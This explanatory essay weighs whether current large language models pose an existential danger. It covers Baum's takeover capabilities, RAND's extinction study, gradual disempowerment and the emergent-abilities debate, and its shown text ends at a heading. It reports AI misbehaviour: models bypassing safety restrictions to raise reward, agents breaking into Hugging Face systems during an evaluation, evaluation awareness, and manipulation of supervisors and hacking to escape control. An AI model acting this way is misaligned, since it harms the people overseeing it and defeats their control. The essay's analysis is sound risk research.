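# Do current large language models pose an existential danger, and can training on text, images and audio produce the reasoning such a danger would need?

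## What exactly is being asked?

Large language models are computer programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. They produce text and, increasingly, images, sound and actions on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and people have argued ever since about whether that ranking is justified.

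The argument tends to conflate two questions. The first is whether today's models pose an existential danger. The second is whether a program that learns from recorded text, images and audio could ever acquire the reasoning that such a danger would seem to require.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, including permanent loss of control over it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) sorts disasters by scope (how many people and generations they reach) and severity (from imperceptible through endurable to crushing), and reserves "existential" for those that crush all, or almost all, future generations.

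A huge death toll does not by itself make a catastrophe existential. The world wars and the Spanish flu killed tens of millions of people, but Bostrom points out that they scarcely show on a graph of world population. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style state that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but Parfit thought the opposite. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

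Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. Permanence is an awkward criterion because, as Greaves notes, someone who described such a takeover shortly afterwards could not be certain that it would last. In practice people have to judge how likely recovery is, and Bostrom asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would not occur. Claims about AI need the same explanation. An engineered disease that killed millions would be an enormous disaster, but to call it existential, one has to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

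### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights in stages.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, much of it from the internet. With text, the task is to predict the next piece. Given "the kettle is coming to the", the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece, "boil", a little more likely. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anything the network comes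 to represent about kettles is there because it improved the predictions, since nobody programs in a description of a kettle. A model that takes in images, audio or video as well as text is called multimodal.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. So developers then give it **instruction training** on smaller, selected sets of examples, such as requests paired with good answers.

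The next stage is **training by reward**, or reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Unlike pretraining, which uses a record of what people wrote, drew or said, this stage trains the model on its own attempts, so "trained on text, images and audio" is an incomplete description of a current model. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explains that a model can learn to bypass safety restrictions if that raises its score.

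Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A model that wrote one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean".

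A model on its own only returns output. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a browser or a computer and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

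### What abstract reasoning is

Abstract reasoning is finding a general rule or structure in a few cases and applying it correctly to new ones that look different. For example, if the letters A, A, B give the answer B, and the numbers 7, 4, 7 give the answer 4, then a low note followed by two high notes gives the low note, because the rule is to pick the item that differs from the other two.

"Take the last item" works for the letters but not the numbers, and "take the middle item" does the reverse. "Take the item that occurs only once" works for both, and for the notes it gives the low one. The low note comes first, unlike the answer in either example, and the notes share only the pattern of same and different with the letters and numbers, so a solver who had learned only what the examples look like would be unable to find the answer.

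If the puzzle, or one much like it, was in a machine's training data, the machine's right answer may be recall. The coffee-bean riddle could easily be on the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem data contamination and gives it as one reason many common tests reveal little about real ability.

### Two claims

**Claim A:** present models pose no existential danger.

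**Claim B:** training on text, images and audio cannot yield the abstract reasoning that such a danger needs.

"Present models" are the most capable ones that developers had released, or that official bodies had assessed, by late 2026. The next release could therefore make A false. B is about a method, so if B is true, it will also hold for next year's models if developers make them the same way. Baum (2024) made the same distinction in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. He judged the models of the time to be well short of what a takeover may need, and considered separately whether deep learning, the technique behind them, has limits that would hold back later models too. He found expert opinion divided on the second question.

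There are four ways for the claims to come out.

If A and B are both true, present models pose no existential danger, at least partly because of how developers make them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) comes close to this position. It argues that AI firms are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity, and it relies on researchers who doubt that predicting the next word leads to general intelligence.

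A could be true even if B is false. A model that reasons as abstractly as any mathematician might still lose its way in long projects, have no money or machinery, or be monitored by people who can switch it off. It might also have no goal that requires a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes models with gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that could not carry out multi-day projects independently. An experiment showing that a model reasons abstractly may therefore count against B without affecting A.

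A could be false and B true. B would guarantee A if the danger needed the reasoning described in B and present models had no other source for it, but both conditions are open. Training by reward might supply what recorded data cannot. Or the catastrophe might take little reasoning by the machine, because people do the thinking or because the machine fails somewhere critical. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, gives an example of such a failure in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, where she says that AI models used in operating nuclear systems could cause catastrophic breakdowns. The danger in that case comes from the model's unreliability. The example is imperfect, since a reactor accident falls far short of an existential catastrophe, and Khlaaf herself objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable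 evidence.

Finally, A and B could both be false, in which case current models already have the reasoning and pose the danger. Few people say this outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, came close in 2023. According to Baum, he held that any system more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, posed an unacceptable risk of takeover.

### Who holds claim B

B has well-known sympathisers, though hardly any of them would put it in exactly these words. Brookings collects several:

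- Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Their sentence leaves images and audio open.
- The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience, and that nothing inside a language model could support experience.
- David Silver of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, expect progress from data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, which is nearer to training by reward than to pretraining.
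- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that AI will have to return to systems that reason with explicit symbols.

Brookings also cites a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, published in March 2025. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. General intelligence is more demanding than abstract reasoning, and the survey is old for this field. For the opposing view, Brookings cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher who argued in 2024 that models' abilities grow with data, model size and computing power, and that techniques such as chain of thought bring out more of those abilities.

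Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. Sceptics say that a model trained on text, images and audio has too little of it. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which can be used to predict how that part will behave in new cases. Optimists reply that a network may have to build a world model to predict its data well.

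### Three ways to pose a danger

Claim A has an ambiguity of its own, because "pose a danger" covers at least three different things.

**Could a current model cause an existential catastrophe?** In the usual scenario, AI systems take control of the world, and humans can no longer stop them or decide their own future. That would require strategy, hacking and manipulating people, among other abilities, and leading assessments do not find that present models have enough of these abilities. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, stressed in September 2026 that existential fears do not concern current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached the same conclusion about loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

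A scientific panel set up by the United Nations seems to disagree, but the two verdicts are compatible because the panel defines loss of control more loosely. Under its definition, control is lost when people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself, and such a situation can be local and brief. In September 2026 the panel examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The incident ended, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. However, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens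 any reassuring verdict, since a model may behave differently once nobody is testing it.

**The model could help people do it.** The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more a person achieves with a model's help than with other available help. Russell thinks human misuse is the higher risk in the next year or two. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is likewise less afraid of AI than of people who use it to oppress, hurt and kill. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes extinction estimates but accepts that software can do terrible damage without any autonomy. B matters less for this kind of danger, because the human supplies the purpose and much of the plan.

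Misuse is a main reason why developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, which is weaker than showing that they would. A model can cross such a threshold and still be very far from anything that would end humanity's future.

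**Current models could be a step towards a successor that poses an existential danger.** Most of the alarm of autumn 2026 is about this possibility. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), fears what would follow if humanity built superintelligent AI with current methods. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts it at one in three in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, but says it depends on what people do next. LeCun considers the risk of takeover overblown, and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Current models are relevant because they already do part of the work on their successors. Anthropic says that Claude wrote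 more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, although Business Standard notes that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened.

None of these forecasts contradicts Russell's remark about current systems. Someone can accept that today's models are incapable of causing an existential catastrophe and still share Turner's forecast of one in three. B matters most to someone who holds both views. If training on recorded data cannot produce the reasoning, larger models of the same kind will lack it too, and a successor that had it would need some other kind of training. If such training can produce it, there is one less reason to expect A to stay true.

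## What would an AI system need in order to cause an existential catastrophe?

No AI system has ever taken over the world, so researchers have no past cases to learn from. Instead, they have imagined a takeover and listed what it would require. Baum's list is the most useful for claim A because he made it to compare with real language models.

### Baum's seven characteristics

Baum divides a takeover catastrophe into two parts: one or more AI systems gain control of the world, and they then use that control in a way that ends in catastrophe. Six capabilities, which he numbers C1 to C6, could help a system gain control:

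- Intelligence amplification (C1): the system can improve its own cognitive abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its own code. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the result is a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement.
- Strategizing (C2): it can plan towards distant goals in a complex environment, against intelligent opponents. This includes knowing what it can do and what others can do.
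- Social manipulation (C3): it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they know they are helping. Its means might be persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion, and its targets might include the people whose job is to supervise it.
- Hacking (C4): it can find and exploit security flaws to escape its developers' restrictions, take over computers or gather information about people.
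- Technology research (C5): it can lead the development of new technologies that give it an advantage over humans, such as weapons or surveillance tools.
- Economic productivity (C6): it can earn money to spend on computing power or influence, or automate so much of the economy that humans are no longer necessary.

The seventh characteristic, dangerous goals (C7), determines what happens next. A goal can be dangerous without being malicious. Baum's example is a system that aims to maximise economic production. It automates the whole economy and leaves most people to starve.

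He combines all seven in what he calls a highly simplified model:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

The risk R of a takeover catastrophe from a particular system is the probability P_T that the system is able to take over, multiplied by the probability P_K that a catastrophe follows if it is able to. With invented values of 10% for P_T and 20% for P_K, the risk would be 2%. If either value is zero, the risk is zero, so a system could be safe because it is too weak or because it has no goal that leads to catastrophe. P_K is about the goals of a system strong enough to take over, so evidence that a much weaker model has harmless goals is only indirect evidence about P_K.

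Baum does not say how the six capabilities combine to give P_T, and he thinks the relation is complex because they support one another. For instance, a system that is good at manipulation can trick someone into giving it a password, and one that earns money can spend it on research. He also warns that these capabilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. The formula is useful for organising evidence, but nobody can use it to calculate the risk.

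Bostrom proposed C1 to C6 in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as requirements for a rapid takeover by one system acting alone. Baum added C7 as a catch-all for whatever makes a capable system cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a shorter list of three conditions in his 2022 report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* **Advanced capability** means great skill at some combination of the activities that bring power today, such as science, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. **Agentic planning** means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. **Strategic awareness** means having a model of the world accurate enough to include what the system could gain from power over people.

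Baum maps Carlsmith's conditions onto C2 to C6, but the two lists differ. Carlsmith has no separate requirement for self-improvement, which Baum considers particularly important if a single system is to take over quickly. Carlsmith also requires only some combination of skills, so a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion might qualify even if it could not do any science. Carlsmith does consider planning essential, and Baum comes close to agreeing, because he finds it difficult to imagine a takeover by a system that cannot strategize.

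### Why it matters whether the capabilities share a source

Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs all six capabilities, and that an AI system has a 50% chance of having each one at the required strength. If the capabilities are independent, the chance that the system has all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If they all depend entirely on one common ability, the system has either all six or none, so the chance that it has all six is 50%, which is 32 times as high.

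Reality could easily lie in between. Suppose the common ability has a 60% chance of being present and none of the six capabilities can exist without it. If it is present, each capability has a 5/6 chance of appearing, independently of the others. Each then has a 50% chance overall (0.6 × 5/6), but the chance of all six is 0.6 × (5/6)^6, or about 20%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover needs all six capabilities. If any four were enough, the chance would rise from 1.6% to about 34% with independent capabilities, but would stay at 50% with one common ability.

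Abstract reasoning is the obvious ability that all six capabilities might depend on. If they all do, and claim B is right, a model that learned only from recorded data would lack all six. If only some do, a model could fail every test of abstract reasoning and still be dangerous at hacking or manipulation.

### Is abstract reasoning necessary?

The case is strongest for strategizing. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so a system could not copy a plan that had worked before. It would have to take general lessons from wars, elections and business and apply them to a situation unlike any of these. Its opponents would also adapt, so a trick that worked once might stop working as soon as they recognised it. Much the same is true of technology research, although researchers can sometimes find new things by trying a very large number of possibilities.

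The other capabilities seem to need less abstract reasoning. People have left an enormous record of how they persuade and deceive one another, and a system could do much of the same by imitating it. Many computer break-ins exploit flaws that somebody has already described. A program needs very little reasoning to copy itself onto another computer, and plenty of paid work is routine. Abstract reasoning would help with all of these, especially against a determined opponent, but they don't all seem to require it. The in-between case is therefore more realistic than either extreme.

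More generally, a catastrophe does not need an intelligent cause, as asteroids and natural pandemics show. A machine has to reason well if it must outwit people who are resisting it, but it may need much less reasoning ability if people do the thinking for it or do not resist.

#### People could misuse AI

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts mostly worry that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. In the first case, the model only has to supply what the people lack, which might be difficult scientific reasoning or might be technical knowledge already in its training data.

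In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* found that two of the 17 global threats it examined had "extinction potential" this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* lists them as nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, both with a low likelihood. The commission's examples of misuse include designing biological weapons and launching ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. These differ greatly in scale, and humanity could recover from an attack on hospitals.

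Misuse could also lead to an existential catastrophe without extinction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* raises the possibility that governments introduce more surveillance to stop people from using dangerous AI, then gradually extend it to other purposes. A regime that could monitor everyone might be very difficult to overthrow. Its AI would mostly recognise faces and sort messages, which takes little abstract reasoning. But the catastrophe would be existential only if the regime lasted, and its rulers might quarrel or lose power as earlier rulers have.

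The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers wars that start because automated systems undermine nuclear deterrence or miscalculate. Better reasoning by these systems could reduce that danger.

#### Harm could accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, typically caused by an extremely capable AI system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI-related harms gradually make society less resilient, until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse.

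No single system has to be very capable for harms to accumulate into a catastrophe. One model might make it easier to spread false news while another makes fraud easier, and the event that finally triggers the collapse might have nothing to do with AI. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less likely than the decisive one, though she writes that it needs further support. The hardest thing to show is that the collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from severe crises before. Listing harms that would slow recovery is not enough to show this.

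#### People could hand over control

Baum describes a gradual takeover as well as a rapid one. In the gradual scenario for language models, companies use the models to automate more and more of the economy, including the computers that run industry, infrastructure and the military. This works well at first and makes a lot of money. Eventually the economy depends so heavily on the models that people cannot remove them without serious breakdowns. Human oversight then fails, the models behave increasingly erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to survive.

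In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's labour and cooperation. In their view, as AI replaces people, those institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

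A gradual takeover needs less cunning than a sudden one, because people voluntarily give AI control, but it may not need less reasoning. For people to become unnecessary, AI would have to do nearly all of their work, including research, management and dealing with problems nobody has seen before. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. The same researcher thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. That forecast assumes AI that reasons at least as well as people.

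Weaker models could still cause the earlier stages. A company may replace an experienced employee with a model that is worse but much cheaper, and if enough companies do this, people may lose the skills those employees had. People would then depend on machines that could not run everything by themselves. That could end in a terrible breakdown, and it is unclear whether the survivors could relearn what they had forgotten.

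### Is abstract reasoning enough?

Even a system that reasons superbly would have to act in the physical world to cause an existential catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

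In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They set aside whether an AI system would try to kill everyone and examined whether it could, using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

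**Nuclear weapons.** The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The Lancet commission seems more pessimistic, since it says nuclear war could cause human extinction. It points out that the resulting famine would affect every region, but such a famine wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

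RAND's researchers also considered how AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government might include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI system might deceive the people in charge, or it might gain unauthorised control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers found that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a launch, but said this could change if governments gave it a role in the decision.

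A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of engineered pathogens might kill almost everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI system would have to find and kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility".

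**Climate.** The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of the plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could disprove their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

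An attacker could also combine these methods. A disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors lived, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The team identified four things that an AI system would need in every case:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control over important physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons
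- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died

Vermeer says a system lacking any one of these would fail, but he considers it plausible that somebody will build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Abstract reasoning is not on the list. It would help a system deceive people, and perhaps break into a chemical plant's computers, but it would not keep a power station running after the staff had died. According to The Sociable, the team thinks the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down once enough people were dead, so a system that attacked too early would destroy itself before it could finish. Baum's list has no separate entry for the ability to operate without people. The closest entry is economic productivity, which can go as far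 as automating the economy until it no longer needs people.

The first item on RAND's list seems to contradict Baum, who allows for catastrophe as a by-product. Bostrom also allows for this in a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. But Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. The two positions are compatible if causing extinction is a step towards another goal. A system might start with a harmless-sounding goal, find that people stand in its way and make killing them an intermediate aim. The attack would be deliberate, even though nobody had given the system that aim.

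#### Taking control may be easier than killing everyone

RAND's study covers only extinction, but existential catastrophe also includes permanent loss of control. This is the main objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers. Conquerors rarely kill the whole population. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI system, once in control, could take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any method.

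This is a good reason not to treat RAND's results as an answer to claim A. But the example of Rotterdam proves less than the Observatory suggests. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, partly because other countries were still fighting, and a global takeover would have to prevent anything similar. So a takeover may require few deaths, but it still requires a great deal of power.

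The Observatory also objects that an AI system far more intelligent than people would not be limited to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. That is true, so no such study can prove that humanity is safe. But the objection does not make any particular method more plausible. The Observatory concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

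An AI system might not need an army or robots of its own if it could get people to act for it. In the slides for his talk *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, Häggström (2023) answers the objection that a language model can only write text by saying that people are an excellent alternative to robots, and that social manipulation is the key capability for using them. The Observatory suggests that AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. This could work for isolated jobs whose purpose is not obvious, but a plan that needed thousands of people for years would be much harder to hide. If the plan killed everyone, there would also be no people left to maintain the machines.

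Robots could eventually remove that last difficulty. In a separate paper, researchers at RAND warn that once people have built and sold robots in very large numbers, a software update might be enough to give hostile AI control of millions of them. They also think that existing good practice in securing such machines could reduce the risk.

### Ability and power

Many of these disagreements come from different views about how easily intelligence turns into power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a system can be extremely good at solving problems and still have little power to change the world. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable in importance to electricity or the internet.

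Part of their argument is about how technologies spread. A review in Jotwell explains their three stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A model's score can therefore jump overnight while its influence on the world hardly changes. This gives people time to notice problems, and they can refuse to let a system make important decisions.

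*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow start does not guarantee that later progress will be slow or controllable. It denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, or that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

Another critic, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced human muscle, people moved on to mental work. It is hard to see what work would be left for them if machines could do that too. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they rely on people to remain in charge. If AI made most decisions faster and better than people, supervisors might keep their formal authority but understand too little to use it.

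Neither reply shows that a clever system could gain power against people's wishes. Baum's model includes capabilities that could help it do so: a system might persuade people to give it access, hack its way in, or earn enough money to buy what it needs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had no permission to be there, so a system can sometimes get access without anyone granting it. But controlling a country, let alone the world, would take far more than breaking into a company's computers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that large groups of AI agents might be only months away from being able to seize control of the internet, at a cost of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some experts consider even that far-fetched, and it would probably not end humanity if it happened.

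People can also make these capabilities less necessary by giving AI systems access themselves. For example, a system that already runs a power grid does not have to hack into it. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), report that companies can currently shut off a system that goes rogue. The people they describe as worried about the longer term expect companies to give AI more autonomy and connect it to power grids, stock markets and military weapons. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thinks such dangers are very far away and is much more worried about an escaped virus. How far away they are depends partly on what people connect AI to.

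## Why did some researchers conclude in 2024 that language models are no existential threat?

In the summer of 2024, researchers in Bath and Darmstadt concluded that language models pose no existential threat, after studying how the models handle tasks they had not been trained for. That same summer, Baum compared models with his list of takeover characteristics and judged the probability of a takeover to be low, though not zero. Developers have since released far more capable models, so neither conclusion settles claim A today. The reasoning is still worth examining because parts of it would apply to any language model.

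### The worry about emergent abilities

Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, but they find it harder to forecast what else it will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic problems right until they had 13 billion weights, and then the scores jumped. The problems were no harder than adding three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit ones.

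If harmless abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too. In the announcement by the University of Bath (2024), Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who led the Bath and Darmstadt study with Iryna Gurevych, describes the fear that larger models might acquire hazardous abilities, including reasoning and planning, that nobody had predicted.

Some researchers doubted that the jumps were real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that strict scoring creates them. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^5. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of perfect answers rises only from 0.2% to 3%. If p rises by the same amount from 0.75 to 0.95, the share rises from 24% to 77%. But the average number of wrong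 digits falls by one in both cases, so a researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress.

Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they tested GPT-3 models on many more arithmetic problems, even the small models did better than chance. Stanford HAI, their university's AI institute, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

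Others disagreed, partly because a score that gives partial credit can hide failure. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that if the correct sum is 9724, the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to another smooth measure, the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers with the correct answer. A model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100%, for instance, scores worse than one that gives each of four options 25%, though neither uses the question.

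Other evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition. Near the critical size, models that differed only in their random settings tended either to succeed or to fail outright. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump in performance.

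Whether progress looks smooth on a graph matters less for safety, because an ability is just as dangerous if everyone predicted it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering a task, and many real tasks are all-or-nothing. Suppose a computer break-in takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. Measuring the individual steps is worthwhile because it might let someone see this jump coming.

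### The Bath and Darmstadt study

The team in Bath and Darmstadt attributed the apparent abilities mainly to **in-context learning**, a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model that has had only pretraining answers 12, because each answer in the examples is one more than the sum. The model's weights do not change. It continues the text in the prompt, and 12 fits the examples better than 11.

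According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The two exceptions were a test of Hindu knowledge, which a model could have memorised, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which requires command of language but little reasoning.

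Models with instruction training can do many tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that models could do with examples. The team inferred that instruction training lets a model use the same ability when it gets only a description of the task, which would reconcile this result with the team's explanation.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych followed up with *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They gave 90 models instruction training and compared them with versions that were given examples instead. The two groups' scores across tasks were significantly correlated, and the researchers concluded that pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do. That is plausible, but the correlation shows only that both kinds tend to do badly on the same tasks, not where the limit is. The models were also small, with 7 or 13 billion weights.

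The argument from these experiments to safety has four steps:

1. In-context learning, memory and command of language together explain what models can do.
2. Models have therefore not developed complex reasoning of their own.
3. They can do only what people's instructions and examples lead them to do, so they remain predictable and controllable.
4. They therefore pose no existential threat.

In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, an essay on a University of Bath blog, Tayyar Madabushi connects in-context learning with control. He argues that anyone who completes a task by following examples needs clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and that a model that depends on such instructions lacks autonomy. He allows that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, but thinks governments should concentrate on existing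 problems such as fake news.

Gurevych was more careful, saying in *TU Darmstadt's LLMs* (2024), a notice about the study, that the results do not mean AI is no threat at all. She says they show that evidence does not support the claim that the complex thinking associated with certain threats is emerging. The notice's headline says such thinking is "not (yet)" possible, whereas Bath's announcement calls models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

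### Does safety follow?

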